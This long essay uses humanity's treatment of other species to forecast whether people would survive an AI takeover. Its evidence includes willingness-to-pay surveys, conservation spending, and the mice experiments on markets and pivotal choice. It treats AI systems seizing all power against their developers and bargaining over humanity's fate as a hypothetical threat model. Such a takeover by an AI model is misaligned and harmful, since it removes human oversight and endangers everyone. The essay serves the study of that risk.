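# What human treatment of other species predicts for people under more powerful AI systems

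## The forecast and the reasoning behind it

Humans have great power over other species and use it inconsistently. They pass laws to protect endangered species and create nature reserves, but they also clear forests for crops and raise billions of animals in factory farms, crowded together and usually indoors, to produce food as cheaply as possible. Some writers on AI risk treat this record as evidence about a future in which AI systems are more powerful than people. They reason that if humans' slight concern for weaker creatures has had visible effects, AI systems that cared slightly about humans might treat them in a comparable way.

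The forecast covers whether people would survive an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them, and if so, how many would survive, where, and with how much say over their own lives. It assumes that there are several such systems, each far more powerful than humanity, and that they have agreed on what to do with the world. Most of them are indifferent to people, but one or more has a human-regarding preference, meaning that it wants existing people to survive or live as they want as an end in itself, and not because they are useful as workers or bargaining chips. The preference is faint, so the system would act on it if that meant giving up almost nothing else it wants.

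A single ruler would act even on its faint wishes if doing so took few resources. With several systems, one system's faint wish would take effect only if the group's decision procedure allowed it. Human laws and markets, as well as human feelings, are therefore relevant to the forecast.

Researchers agree that an AI takeover would be a disaster but disagree about how it would end. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). Christiano is also the best-known defender of the idea that AI systems might spare people out of slight concern, but in 2023 he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues,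 2025) gives the bleaker view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone with anything like today's understanding builds AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI is about how far a very small amount of caring would protect people.

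### The gorilla problem

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), one faction wants to destroy all machines, arguing that they will otherwise come to stand at least as far above people as people stand above animals. Stuart Russell retells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) and names the modern version the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have, in Russell's words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

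Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the gorilla problem, but he was not the first to make the comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) had already observed in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. The Oxford Martin School (2014) extended the comparison to "many animal species" when it announced the book. The choice of animal matters because human power has affected gorillas, rats and chickens very differently.

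The argument so far is about power, and Russell (2022) sets it out in three steps in *If We Succeed*: intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; so humans will have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. This argument does not show what the stronger party will want to do with the weaker one. Gorillas' future depends on what humans allow, for example, and humans have so far let them survive. The forecast assumes that humans have already lost control and is about what would happen next.

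Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that comparing people to gorillas suggests helplessness without establishing which capacities would make people helpless relative to a machine. The objection is fair against anyone who uses gorillas to show that a takeover will happen. It is weaker against a forecast that is conditional on takeover, but anyone who predicts AI conduct from human conduct still needs to explain which properties humans and AI systems share besides being much stronger than the other party.

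Animals are used here mainly because there is so little other evidence. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI system deciding what to do with people, and Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, knew of no earlier attempt to forecast the risk from classes of past cases. Human treatment of other species is the only observed case of a much more capable species that has some concern for weaker ones. One case is a poor sample, but using it is better than arguing without any cases.

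### One part in a million

Christiano made the best-known use of that sample in 2023. He argued that people care a little about actual cows getting what those cows want, beyond enjoying having cows to look at. People kill cows to serve some other goal, and would not do it for an arbitrarily trivial reason. He claimed that humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weaker agents exist, where an agent is anything that acts on preferences. Cows would get only a small part of that. He offered the figure as a safe judgement and did not support it with spending data.

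These fractions are very small. Russell put the output of the world economy at $76 trillion a year. A millionth of that is $76 million a year for all weaker creatures on Earth combined, and a trillionth is $76.

Christiano chose a trillionth because he was arguing against people who, as he read them, were about 90% sure that an AI system would care about humans less than that, or not at all. Humans are the only very capable minds anyone has observed, and by his figure they care at least a million times more than that. He thought it strange to be so confident that the next kind of mind would care so much less. He was replying to Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubted both that humans have the relevant kind of concern and that AI systems would acquire it.

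People who repeat the claim often leave out two of its limits. It is about what people *would* give, which may be much more or less than what they do give, and it covers only the help they would provide, not the harm they do. Other participants in the debate pointed out that humanity devotes far more to things animals would hate, such as producing meat, than to protecting them. Both statements can be true, since someone can sincerely give a millionth of their income to wildlife and spend a hundredth of it on chicken.

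### Strength, cost and agreement

Christiano measures concern by the fraction of all its resources that an agent would give up to satisfy a preference. This report calls that fraction the agent's *resource share*. Suppose a woman with $1 million in total would pay at most $1 to keep a species of frog in existence. Her resource share for the frog is one millionth. It is still one millionth if somebody else saves the frog and she pays nothing, because resource share measures what she is willing to pay rather than what she spends.

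The other half of the calculation is the *cost of sparing*, which is what the stronger party gives up by leaving a weaker species, or humanity, alive and undisturbed. If AI systems intended to collect all the Sun's light, leaving the Earth its sunshine would mean giving up about one part in two billion of the total. A resource share of one millionth is about two thousand times larger than that, while a share of one trillionth is more than 400 times too small. An agent deciding alone spares the weaker party if its resource share is larger than the cost of sparing, so long as nothing else it wants requires the weaker party to be gone.

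Sparing people would take half a billionth of the resources of a civilization that already has the whole Sun to work with. It would take a much larger share early on, when the systems have only the Earth to build on, may be in a hurry, and would have to work around eight billion people and their farmland. So someone can believe that AI systems would care a little about people and also that billions might die. Christiano had the dangers of rapid industrialization and conflict in mind when he gave his 50%.

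Many writers on advanced AI suppose that several systems would combine their preferences into a *joint utility function*, a single ranking of outcomes that they agree to pursue together. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) For example, system A wants only computing hardware. It scores a world without people at 100 and a world with people at 99.99, because people take up a little room. System B also wants hardware but likes people slightly, so it scores the two worlds at 100 and 101. Because A is much stronger, they agree to add nine-tenths of A's score to one-tenth of B's. The world without people gets 100, and the world with people gets 0.9 × 99.99 + 0.1 × 101 = 100.091, so the people survive. If B had scored the world with people at only 100.05, the total would have been 99.996, and the people would have died. A's scores carry nine times the weight of B's,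 so the people survive only if B's gain from keeping them is more than nine times A's loss.

A respectable argument supports using a weighted sum. Caspar Oesterheld reasons that agents who want all the gains available from cooperating should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. He was writing about civilizations too far apart to meet, but the arithmetic does not depend on distance. An undated explainer, *What is a "value handshake"?*, describes a rougher bargain, in which two superintelligent systems foresee how a war between them would go and avoid fighting it. They might divide the universe in proportion to their strength or their chance of winning, or merge into one system that pursues a weighted average of their goals. If strength sets the weights, a mild preference held by a weak system counts for very little.

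A joint utility function is only one kind of *decision rule*, a procedure that turns individual preferences into a group's action. Others include majority vote, unanimity, a market and a court applying a statute. The same preferences can lead to different outcomes under different rules. Suppose four AI systems would gain slightly from clearing people off some land, and a fifth would prefer that the people stay. Under majority vote, the four systems clear the land. If clearing it requires unanimous consent, the fifth system blocks it. In a market, the fifth system can buy the land, and the outcome depends on the price.

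Humans decide what happens to animals through legislatures, courts and markets, and they have never written down a joint utility function for anything. Using the human record to predict how AI systems that maximize a weighted sum would behave means applying results from one set of decision rules to another. This makes the forecast harder to defend.

### Saving a species and treating its members well

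People who say that humans care about animals may mean either of two things. *Conservation* is concern that a species or habitat continues to exist, whatever happens to individual animals. *Animal welfare* is concern for how individual animals live and die. One can succeed without the other. Chickens are about as secure as any bird species, with billions alive at any time, but a great many of them spend their short lives in factory farms. A zoo can also give the last few members of a species excellent care while the species dies out.

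AI systems that valued *Homo sapiens* only as a species, as a conservationist might, could be content with a few thousand people in a well-run enclosure, even if nearly everyone now alive had died. Systems that cared about individual people would treat those deaths as the main thing to avoid. Christiano's claim was about individuals and what they want for themselves, which includes more than their health. Endangered-species laws and nature reserves, the cases that look most encouraging, mostly express concern for species and habitats, so they are evidence about a preference that might leave most people dead.

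### What the inference needs

Laid out in full, the reasoning from animals to people has four premises:

1. Concern for weaker creatures has a measurable strength.
2. Group decisions turn concern of a given strength into outcomes in a regular way.
3. The record of human conduct shows which outcomes those are.
4. AI systems resemble humans in the respects that matter.

Each of them can fail. Measurement is difficult if people hold conflicting preferences about animals, as the donor who buys chicken does. There may then be no single strength of human concern to measure, and the answer will depend on which behaviour a researcher counts.

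The premise assumes a regularity that is hard to show. If the same mild public sympathy produces a strict law for one animal and nothing for another, then something other than the strength of the sympathy explains the difference, and we could not predict what a group of AI systems will do from knowing one system's share of resources. The premise also assumes that the systems have already settled on an agreement. While they are still competing, a system that spends resources on people may lose ground to one that spends nothing, and a very faint preference could disappear before there is any agreement for it to influence.

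The forecast depends largely on which cases are included, since the record contains both the mountain gorilla, which survives, and the passenger pigeon, which is extinct. The record is also incomplete, because humans have had industrial technology for only a few centuries, a short time in the life of a species. Some animals that have survived so far may still die out.

Some differences between the two cases are worse for people, and others are better. Humans evolved among other animals and still depend on them, but AI systems need not evolve among people or depend on them. However, developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for answers that people like, and gorillas had no such influence over human development. Field reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke alongside Christiano in Toronto, warned that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they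 intended. People, unlike cows, could also say what they want in words to a system able to understand them.

Because the inference needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each combine into a large doubt about the whole. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about 41%. The other 59% is the chance that the animal record is a poor guide, not the chance of extinction. In that case, people might fare better than gorillas have or much worse, and an estimate would have to rest on other evidence.

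## Measuring how much people care about other species

Researchers have measured human concern for other species mainly by polling people's opinions, asking what they would pay, adding up donations, and adding up government spending. As shares of income, the last three range from about four parts in a thousand down to two or three parts in a million. Opinion polls can't be expressed that way. How closely the results match Christiano's figure of a millionth depends mostly on which measure is used.

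### What people tell pollsters

American support for the Endangered Species Act, the main US law against extinction, has hardly moved in thirty years. *Support for the US Endangered Species Act Is High and Steady* (Vucetich, Bruskotter and colleagues, 2025) compares six national surveys from 1996 to 2025 and finds that about 84% of people supported the act and about 12% opposed it. In the paper's own survey, from January 2025, 58% wanted the act to be more protective than it is. Even among people who called themselves extremely conservative, 76% supported it, and support was about the same in towns and in the countryside. *Administration weakens endangered species protections despite overwhelming public support* (2026), from the campaign group IFAW, reports that 84% of people in July 2026 supported the broader idea that the country should prioritize preventing extinction.

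None of the questions about supporting the act mentioned a price. In 2011 and 2014, pollsters asked whether people supported or opposed a law to protect all wildlife, plants and fish in danger of extinction, a description that made the law easy to support. The 2025 survey came closer to a trade-off, with a question about how to divide the effort if there is too little money for every species. About 78% preferred giving every species minimal protection, by making it illegal to kill or harm them, to protecting some fully and others not at all. A ban on harming animals appears to cost respondents nothing, though it may cost landowners money.

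The polls on farming are odder, because many respondents support banning the production of food they buy every week. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, has run a survey on animals and food since 2017. In the October 2021 round, 52.7% of people with an opinion supported a ban on factory farming, 49.1% a ban on slaughterhouses and 38.8% a ban on all animal farming (Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*). Only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian. In the 2017 round, 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it.

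Two agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University, Norwood and Murray, found the 2017 results hard to believe, so they repeated the slaughterhouse question and also found 47% support. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that people could not eat meat without them. About 27% of the supporters said they had not known, which left 34% of the sample in favour. According to University of Illinois Extension (2018), the researchers thought even 34% was an overestimate, partly because earlier questions had invited people to express discomfort about how the food industry uses animals.

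A different wording brought the figure down much further. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports a survey in which 700 Americans saw an argument for banning slaughterhouses and one against. Support was 20.4%, and only 7.9% among those who also had to explain their answer. The margins of error are wide, so the gap between those two numbers deserves little weight. But a second survey of 2,698 people, who also had to explain their answers, found 15.7% in favour and 67.7% opposed. The wording of the arguments must have affected the results, since the case against the ban assured readers that existing practices are humane, which critics of factory farming deny. Still, support for the same ban ranged from 8% to 49% depending on how the pollster asked.

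Majorities are larger on milder questions. In Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, between 82% and 85% of Americans opposed close confinement and the killing of newly hatched chicks. But few people consider such issues a priority. In Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US*, 56% of British and 45% of American respondents supported a ban on factory farming, but only about 1% placed the subject among their three most important issues. The Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *Farm Animal Welfare in British Public Opinion* (2026) reported a similar combination of support and low priority from a June 2026 poll of 2,050 British adults. The foundation is a campaign group, so it has no obvious motive to understate how much the issue matters to voters.

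The usual error at this step is to treat a survey answer as a willingness to give something up. A person who ticks "support" gives up nothing, so the answer doesn't show what share of their resources they would give. The 84% measures how many people expressed support, and it would be the same whether each of them would pay a dollar to prevent an extinction or a tenth of their income. Questions about hypothetical money have the same problem. In an earlier round of the Sentience Institute's survey, respondents said they would give $5.97 of a hypothetical $10 to a farmed-animal charity.

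### What people say they would pay

Economists ask about hypothetical payments more carefully, using *contingent valuation* surveys. The interviewer describes a programme that would save a species and asks how much the household would pay for it, usually through a tax or a trust fund. This at least gives an answer in money, which is a suitable unit for measuring how much people care.

Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, gathered 67 such estimates from 31 American studies and converted them to 2006 dollars. The average household would pay $8 a year for the striped shiner, a small fish, $35 for the gray whale, $39 for the bald eagle and $56 for the whooping crane. In studies of one-time payments, the averages ranged from $23 for the Arctic grayling, another fish, to $297 for the bald eagle, with the humpback whale at $240.

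*The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019), a later and wider analysis, covered 109 estimates from 19 countries. The average was a one-off sum of $414 per household per species, which is about 130 millionths of the lifetime earnings of a household that earns $80,000 a year for forty years. That is for one species, whereas Christiano's millionth was for all weaker agents together.

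David Pannell was one of the economists on that team. In *The worth of wildlife* (2019), a post on his blog Pannell Discussions, he complained that an amazing number of surveys never told people what would happen to the species without the programme, so respondents could not know what they were paying for. The team had to discard many studies, and the estimates in those it kept still ranged from $1 to $4,400.

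The answers also can't be multiplied across species to measure total concern. The 17 species and groups for which Richardson and Loomis report yearly payments average about $48 each. More than 1,300 American species were on the endangered and threatened list at the time, and at $48 each they would cost a household about $63,000 a year, more than the typical American household earned. No economist claims that people would pay this. Each respondent was asked about only one species or a handful, and didn't have to set aside money for the others.

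Nobel, Lizin and colleagues (2020), in *Are biodiversity losses valued differently when they are caused by human activities?*, come closer to estimating a total. They used only estimates of *non-use value*, which is what people would pay to know that wildlife and habitats will continue to exist, apart from any hunting, eating or watching. From 159 estimates, they predicted that people would pay between 0.2% and 0.4% of average income each year (2,000 to 4,000 millionths) to avoid biodiversity losses that humans cause.

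Non-use value is the closest measure in survey economics of caring about other species for their own sake, but not a very close one. It includes the wish to leave forests to one's grandchildren, which is a concern for people. Nobel and colleagues also found signs that respondents would pay more to prevent damage by humans than to prevent damage from other causes. Some of the money may therefore reflect a wish to avoid guilt, and an agent that felt no guilt about the damage would presumably pay less.

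### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known experimental evidence against this kind of survey comes from the early 1990s. William Desvousges and colleagues told shoppers in two Georgia malls that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that nets over the ponds would save them. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. On average, the three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 for the nets. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by a tenth, so the implied value of one bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Economists call this *insensitivity to scope*.

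Parties with a financial stake funded research on both sides of the dispute that followed. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the state paid for a contingent valuation study, which estimated that the American public would be willing to pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012), who worked on that study and defends the method, recounts that Alaska shared the results with Exxon and that the company settled for roughly that sum. Exxon paid for research on the other side, including the bird study. The financial stakes explain why the argument has gone on so long, but they don't make either result wrong.

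Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that answers in dollars express an attitude and are a poor guide to economic preferences. This would explain the flat offers. In their account, a shopper pictures one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, feels bad, and names a sum that matches the feeling, regardless of how many birds there are. If they are right, $80 measures how upsetting the image is and can't be used to calculate a resource share.

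Defenders of the method reply that the shoppers also read that the birds at stake were much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the population. Someone could reasonably regard all three as small. Similar offers are sensible if a shopper cared about conservation, since none of the three losses threatens the population. They make little sense if the shopper cared about animal welfare, because by that standard 200,000 deaths by oil are a hundred times as bad as 2,000.

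Richardson and Loomis compared studies and found that people offered more when the programme would do more for the population, but the comparison does not settle how much more. Changing the population by 100% instead of 50% adds about $5 to a household's offer under their linear equation but nearly doubles it under their logarithmic equations, and both kinds explain about 70% of the variation in the same data. Under the linear equation, people also offer only about $50 more for a single payment than for a payment every year. Somebody who promises $39 a year for the bald eagle will have spent more than the corresponding one-off sum by the third year, so respondents seem to have given little thought to how often they would be paying.

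Insensitivity to scope would matter for the forecast about AI even if the average offer were generous. An agent whose concern worked like the shoppers' would give nearly as much to save a few thousand people as to save eight billion. If saving each additional person took more resources, it would save only the few thousand.

### Whose lives, and which animals

In *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2019), psychologists Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber built a questionnaire to measure *speciesism*, the practice of giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. Scores differed widely between people, stayed stable over four weeks, and predicted how much money and time participants gave to help animals. Beliefs about how intelligent animals are and how much they can feel explained only part of why people valued some species less than others.

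Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving some number of humans and some number of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most of them chose ten pigs over one human. The researchers concluded that people probably learn the adult ranking from those around them. How much people value other species may therefore depend on their upbringing rather than being fixed by human nature.

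How people rank humans and animals also doesn't show what share of their resources they would give to each. An adult who would let a hundred dogs die to save one stranger may still spend freely on a dog when no stranger is in danger, and many do. Americans spent about $147 billion on their pets in 2023. Much of that money pays for companionship, and most of the rest goes to animals the owners know personally.

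Species that people find attractive do better on nearly every measure. Subroy and colleagues' average was $572 for "charismatic" species, typically large vertebrates such as elephants, pandas and whales, and $106 for the rest. In an Australian survey that Pannell Discussions (2022) describes, yearly offers ranged from $7 for the Boggomoss snail to $129 for the numbat, a striped marsupial that is the state emblem of Western Australia. Richardson and Loomis's logarithmic equations imply that charisma multiplies an offer by two or three, but their full linear equation shows no effect. None of the fish counted as charismatic, so it is hard to separate the effect of charisma from the effect of not being a fish.

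Donors behave the same way. Nearly all the animals that Americans kill or keep for use are farm animals, but most of the money given to animal charities goes to groups that look after dogs and cats. Chickens are at a disadvantage because they are neither rare nor, to most people, appealing.

### Shares of world output

Money people have spent is better evidence than money they say they would spend. World output in 2023 was about $106 trillion, so one millionth of it was about $106 million, compared with $76 million using Russell's older figure.

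The newest total for spending on nature, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) report *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), is $220 billion in 2023. It covers "nature-based solutions", a category that includes protecting, restoring and managing ecosystems. Governments supplied close to 90% of it. Private sources supplied $23 billion, according to IISD's *UNEP Report Calls for Increase in NbS Investment to Meet Global Goals*, and some of that was business investment. Giving USA, an annual tally of American charity, put 2023 donations to environmental and animal groups, including animal shelters and climate campaigns, at about $21 billion. Charities for farmed animals receive far less. People who fund them have put the worldwide total in recent years at very roughly $200 million to $300 million.

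| Measure | Amount per year | Share of output or income | Multiple of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated non-use value (Nobel and colleagues) | hypothetical | 0.2–0.4% | 2,000–4,000 |
| World spending on nature-based solutions (UNEP) | $220 billion | 0.21% | about 2,100 |
| US gifts to environmental and animal groups | $21 billion | 0.08% of US output | about 760 |
| Private part of the world total (IISD) | $23 billion | 0.02% | about 220 |
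| Farmed-animal charities worldwide | $200–300 million | 0.0002–0.0003% | 2–3 |

The first two rows both show about 0.2% of income, but they measure payment for different things, so the match does not show that people pay what they say they would for nature. Nobel and colleagues tried to exclude every practical benefit to humans, whereas nature-based solutions are supposed to benefit humans, such as mangroves that blunt storm surges and forests that keep a river clean.

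Spending that protects a species reflects care for it if the payer would keep paying even if it could get the same benefit without the species. New York City pays to protect the hills its drinking water comes from, partly because the alternative is a very expensive filtration plant. The birds in those hills also benefit. If filtration became cheap, the city would lose much of its reason to pay, and the birds would have to rely on people who care about them. The city's spending is comparable to an AI system keeping people alive because they are useful.

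Nobody has divided the $220 billion by motive, but Christiano's claim seems to hold for conservation even if only a small share is spent for the species' own sake. A tenth would be about 210 millionths of world output, and a hundredth would be about 21 millionths. The share would have to fall to about one dollar in 2,000 before the total dropped to his figure.

An older report, *Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020), gives a similar result. It estimates that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15% of output at the time. The difference between 0.15% and 0.21% isn't evidence of growing concern, because the two reports count different things.

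Like Christiano's figure, these totals leave out the harm. Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* reports UNEP's figure that $7.3 trillion, about 7% of world output, went into activities that damage nature in 2023. Governments subsidized fuel and farming because people wanted cheap energy and food.

Christiano's claim, though, was about respecting what individual creatures want, and most conservation spending has a different aim. Giving to farmed-animal charities is closer to what he meant. It comes to two or three millionths, which is above his threshold but hardly "well over" it. The figure is too low in one respect, because it omits the extra that shoppers pay for eggs and meat from better-treated animals, although some of them pay it for taste or their own health. It also describes the average person poorly, because a few foundations provide a large part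 of the money and most people give nothing.

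## Seeing what group decisions do to that concern

People decide separately whether to give to farmed-animal charities, and their donations add up to two or three millionths of world output. If the same people had voted on a tax for the purpose, the total could have been much larger or smaller, even if their concern for the animals were the same. The decision rule can easily affect the total more than the strength of people's concern does.

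Suppose eight people decide whether eight mice die, and each person independently has a 46% chance of agreeing to the killing. If one person's agreement is enough to kill the mice, they survive only when all eight people refuse, which has a probability of 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%. If all eight people must agree, the mice die with a probability of 0.46⁸, or about 0.2%.

| What it takes to kill the mice | Chance that they survive |
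|---|---|
| Any one of the eight agrees | 0.7% |
| At least five of the eight agree | 72% |
| All eight agree | 99.8% |

The people are equally kind in every row, but someone who saw only the outcomes might conclude that the first group hated mice and the last group loved them.

### Ten euros or a mouse

The 46% comes from an experiment in *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy but surplus, and laboratories would normally have gassed them. The experimenters kept alive the ones that participants saved. Before choosing, participants saw a picture of a mouse and a video of mice dying in gas. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus.

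In the simplest version, 124 people each chose alone between €10 and the life of one mouse, and 57 of them (46%) took the money. Another 96 people made this choice at each of a list of prices rising from €2.50 to €50, and the experimenters carried out one of the choices at random (Deckers, Falk and colleagues, 2021, *Homo Moralis*). About as many people accepted €10 or less as in the simple version.

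The rest of the experiment took place in markets. In the two-person market, a seller who owned a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed on a price, they got the money and the mouse died. If they didn't, the mouse lived and neither earned anything from the trade. The larger market had seven buyers and nine sellers. Both markets ran for ten rounds, but only one round, drawn at random, counted.

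Falk and Szech classed sellers as willing to kill a mouse if the lowest price they would accept in any round was €10 or less. By that measure, 72% of the 36 sellers in two-person markets and 76% of the 54 sellers in larger markets were willing. Sellers in the larger markets asked for only about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Markets had no similar effect when people traded credit at a local store instead of mice.

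Under every arrangement, some people never accepted a deal. *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the paper on this point, reports that 27.1% of the people with the price list refused even €50, while 22.2% of traders in the two-person market and 24.1% in the larger one never traded. Falk and Szech speculated that these people were following a rule that a life has no price. That explanation suits the price list better than the markets, where no trader could get more than €20. The larger market also had nine sellers and only seven buyers, so at least two sellers had to end each round without a deal, even if they were willing to trade.

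Even the people who turned down only €10 gave up a generous share of their resources for one mouse. Someone who will earn €2 million in a lifetime gives up five millionths of it by refusing €10. But the participants had just watched a video of mice dying, and nobody asked them to make the same sacrifice for every mouse in Germany.

### Markets or repetition

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Holly Doremus, the law professor who wrote the Legal Planet post, was inclined to believe that bargaining weakens moral intuitions but thought "erode" was too strong, because the experiment couldn't show lasting change in the participants.

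The economists Breyer and Weimann (2014) objected to nearly everything else. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, they argued that Falk and Szech had reversed the labels on their market and individual treatments. Most consumers accept the listed price without haggling, as when a shopper picks fair-trade chocolate over the ordinary kind, and so did the people who decided alone about the mouse. Haggling over a fixed sum is more typical of wage talks or diplomacy. On Breyer and Weimann's reading, people behaved better in the treatment that most resembled a market.

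They also pointed out that about the same share of mice died when people decided alone (45.9%) as in the two-person market (47.7%). More people were willing to kill in the market, but a death required two people to agree. Falk and Szech replied that if the market had not changed people's values, requiring two people to agree should have cut deaths to about 21% (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann rejected this calculation because a buyer who would settle for €4 can strike a deal with a seller who wants €15. They are right that 21% is too low a benchmark. Still, requiring two people's consent instead of one's ought to protect mice better, and in this experiment it did not.

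The most damaging criticism was that the conditions differed in several ways at once. People deciding alone made one choice, while the traders had ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested the effects of the market and the number of rounds separately. They recruited 666 people in Zurich, 62 of whom only judged how acceptable others would find the choice. The rest took part in one of four treatments, with or without a market and with one round or ten. The potential victim was a leprosy patient in India instead of a mouse. If participants took the money, up to 20 Swiss francs between two people, the experimenters would not donate the 60 francs that paid for an operation.

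In the market treatments, two people had three minutes to agree on a split. In the others, one person decided which splits to accept and the second had no say, so the sum of money and the number of people were the same as in the market treatments. The table shows the share of people who would give up the patient's operation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
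| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The change from the top left of the table to the bottom right matches the original result almost exactly. Nearly all of that change comes from the number of rounds, and the remaining gap between 69.4% and 74.5% is well within what chance could produce.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from the way Bartling and colleagues counted. Like Falk and Szech, they classified people by the lowest price they would accept in any of ten rounds, so someone whose answers varied had ten chances to be counted as willing. Among the 57 people in the ten-round treatment without a market whose answers varied, 89.5% counted as willing by their lowest price, but only 42.1% by their highest. When the researchers used each person's median price instead, the ten-round shares fell to about 57% with or without a market. That is still higher than 41%, so repetition seems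 to have had some effect. The share stayed roughly level from round to round, so people did not gradually harden. The researchers suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

This means the original experiment is not evidence against markets, but the hypothesis may still be true. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, gave everyone the same number of repetitions and still found some effect. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When each trader could make only one trade per round, people were somewhat more willing to cancel donations than when they decided alone. When a single trader could supply or buy all the units the market could trade, the concern disappeared altogether. In that market, 83% of participants tried to make trades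 that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16% when each trader was limited to one trade.

The result in the unrestricted market was just as bad when the researchers formed groups in which everyone had similar, middling morals and knew it, which suggests that a few callous traders were not responsible for most of the damage. Participants also rated the trades as about equally inappropriate in every market. They still thought it was wrong to cancel vaccines, but they could tell themselves that somebody else would make the trade if they didn't.

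Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran 45 experimental designs from different research teams to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, but the results differed between designs by much more than sampling error would explain, so no single design in this literature deserves much trust. There is probably no general answer to whether "markets" make people crueller. The effect of being replaceable has more consistent support, and it doesn't require a market.

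### Being pivotal

A person is *pivotal* if their own choice changes what the group does. Someone who decides alone about a mouse is always pivotal. In a group of eight where one person's consent is enough to kill the mice, someone who refuses saves them only if the other seven also refuse.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this rule on 128 people in sixteen groups of eight. Everyone in a group chose at the same moment whether to take €10 or nothing, and if anyone took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone, even though eight lives were at stake instead of one. At least one person took the money in every group, so all the mice died.

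So the 46% in the eight-person calculation does not stay fixed when the rule changes. The reason is easy to see in money. Suppose that a woman minds the deaths of the eight mice as much as losing €100. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will refuse, her own refusal is worth €50 to her, and she turns down the €10. If she thinks the chance is 2%, refusing is worth €2, and she takes the money. In general, someone who weighs consequences in this way takes the money whenever

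*c* ≤ 1/*p*,

where *c* is how much they mind the deaths, in multiples of €10, and *p* is the chance that they are pivotal. With 58.6% of people taking the money, the true value of *p* was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%. At those odds, only someone who minded the deaths as much as losing about €4,800 would refuse.

Most participants thought their chances of being pivotal were much better than that, which probably led some of them to refuse the money. Those who thought their chances were low took the money more often. But about 18% of the people who were certain they could not save the mice refused it anyway.

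Falk and colleagues used participants' choices and beliefs to estimate that, on average, a participant minded the eight deaths as much as losing €71. A group of eight therefore accepted at most €80 for deaths that its members together minded as much as losing about €568. The estimates also imply that only about 9% of people would have chosen to kill eight mice if deciding alone. These figures are rough because they assume a particular statistical distribution of concern across people, but the gap is very large.

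A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and no group produced a donation. When the groups played again after learning the donation was gone, the share taking the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while people deciding alone behaved as they had the first time. In another version, the eight people in each group chose one after another and could see what had happened so far. Once one person had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who chose later took the money, and only two of the thirty groups saved it for the children.

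Nobody in these experiments faced the opposite rule, under which the mice die only if all eight people agree. One person's choice is unlikely to decide the outcome under that rule either, so some people would presumably take the money and rely on someone else to refuse. But this effect would limit itself, because each extra person who took the money would make the next refusal more likely to save the mice, whereas under the rule in the experiments, where one consent is enough to kill, it makes everyone else's refusal more futile.

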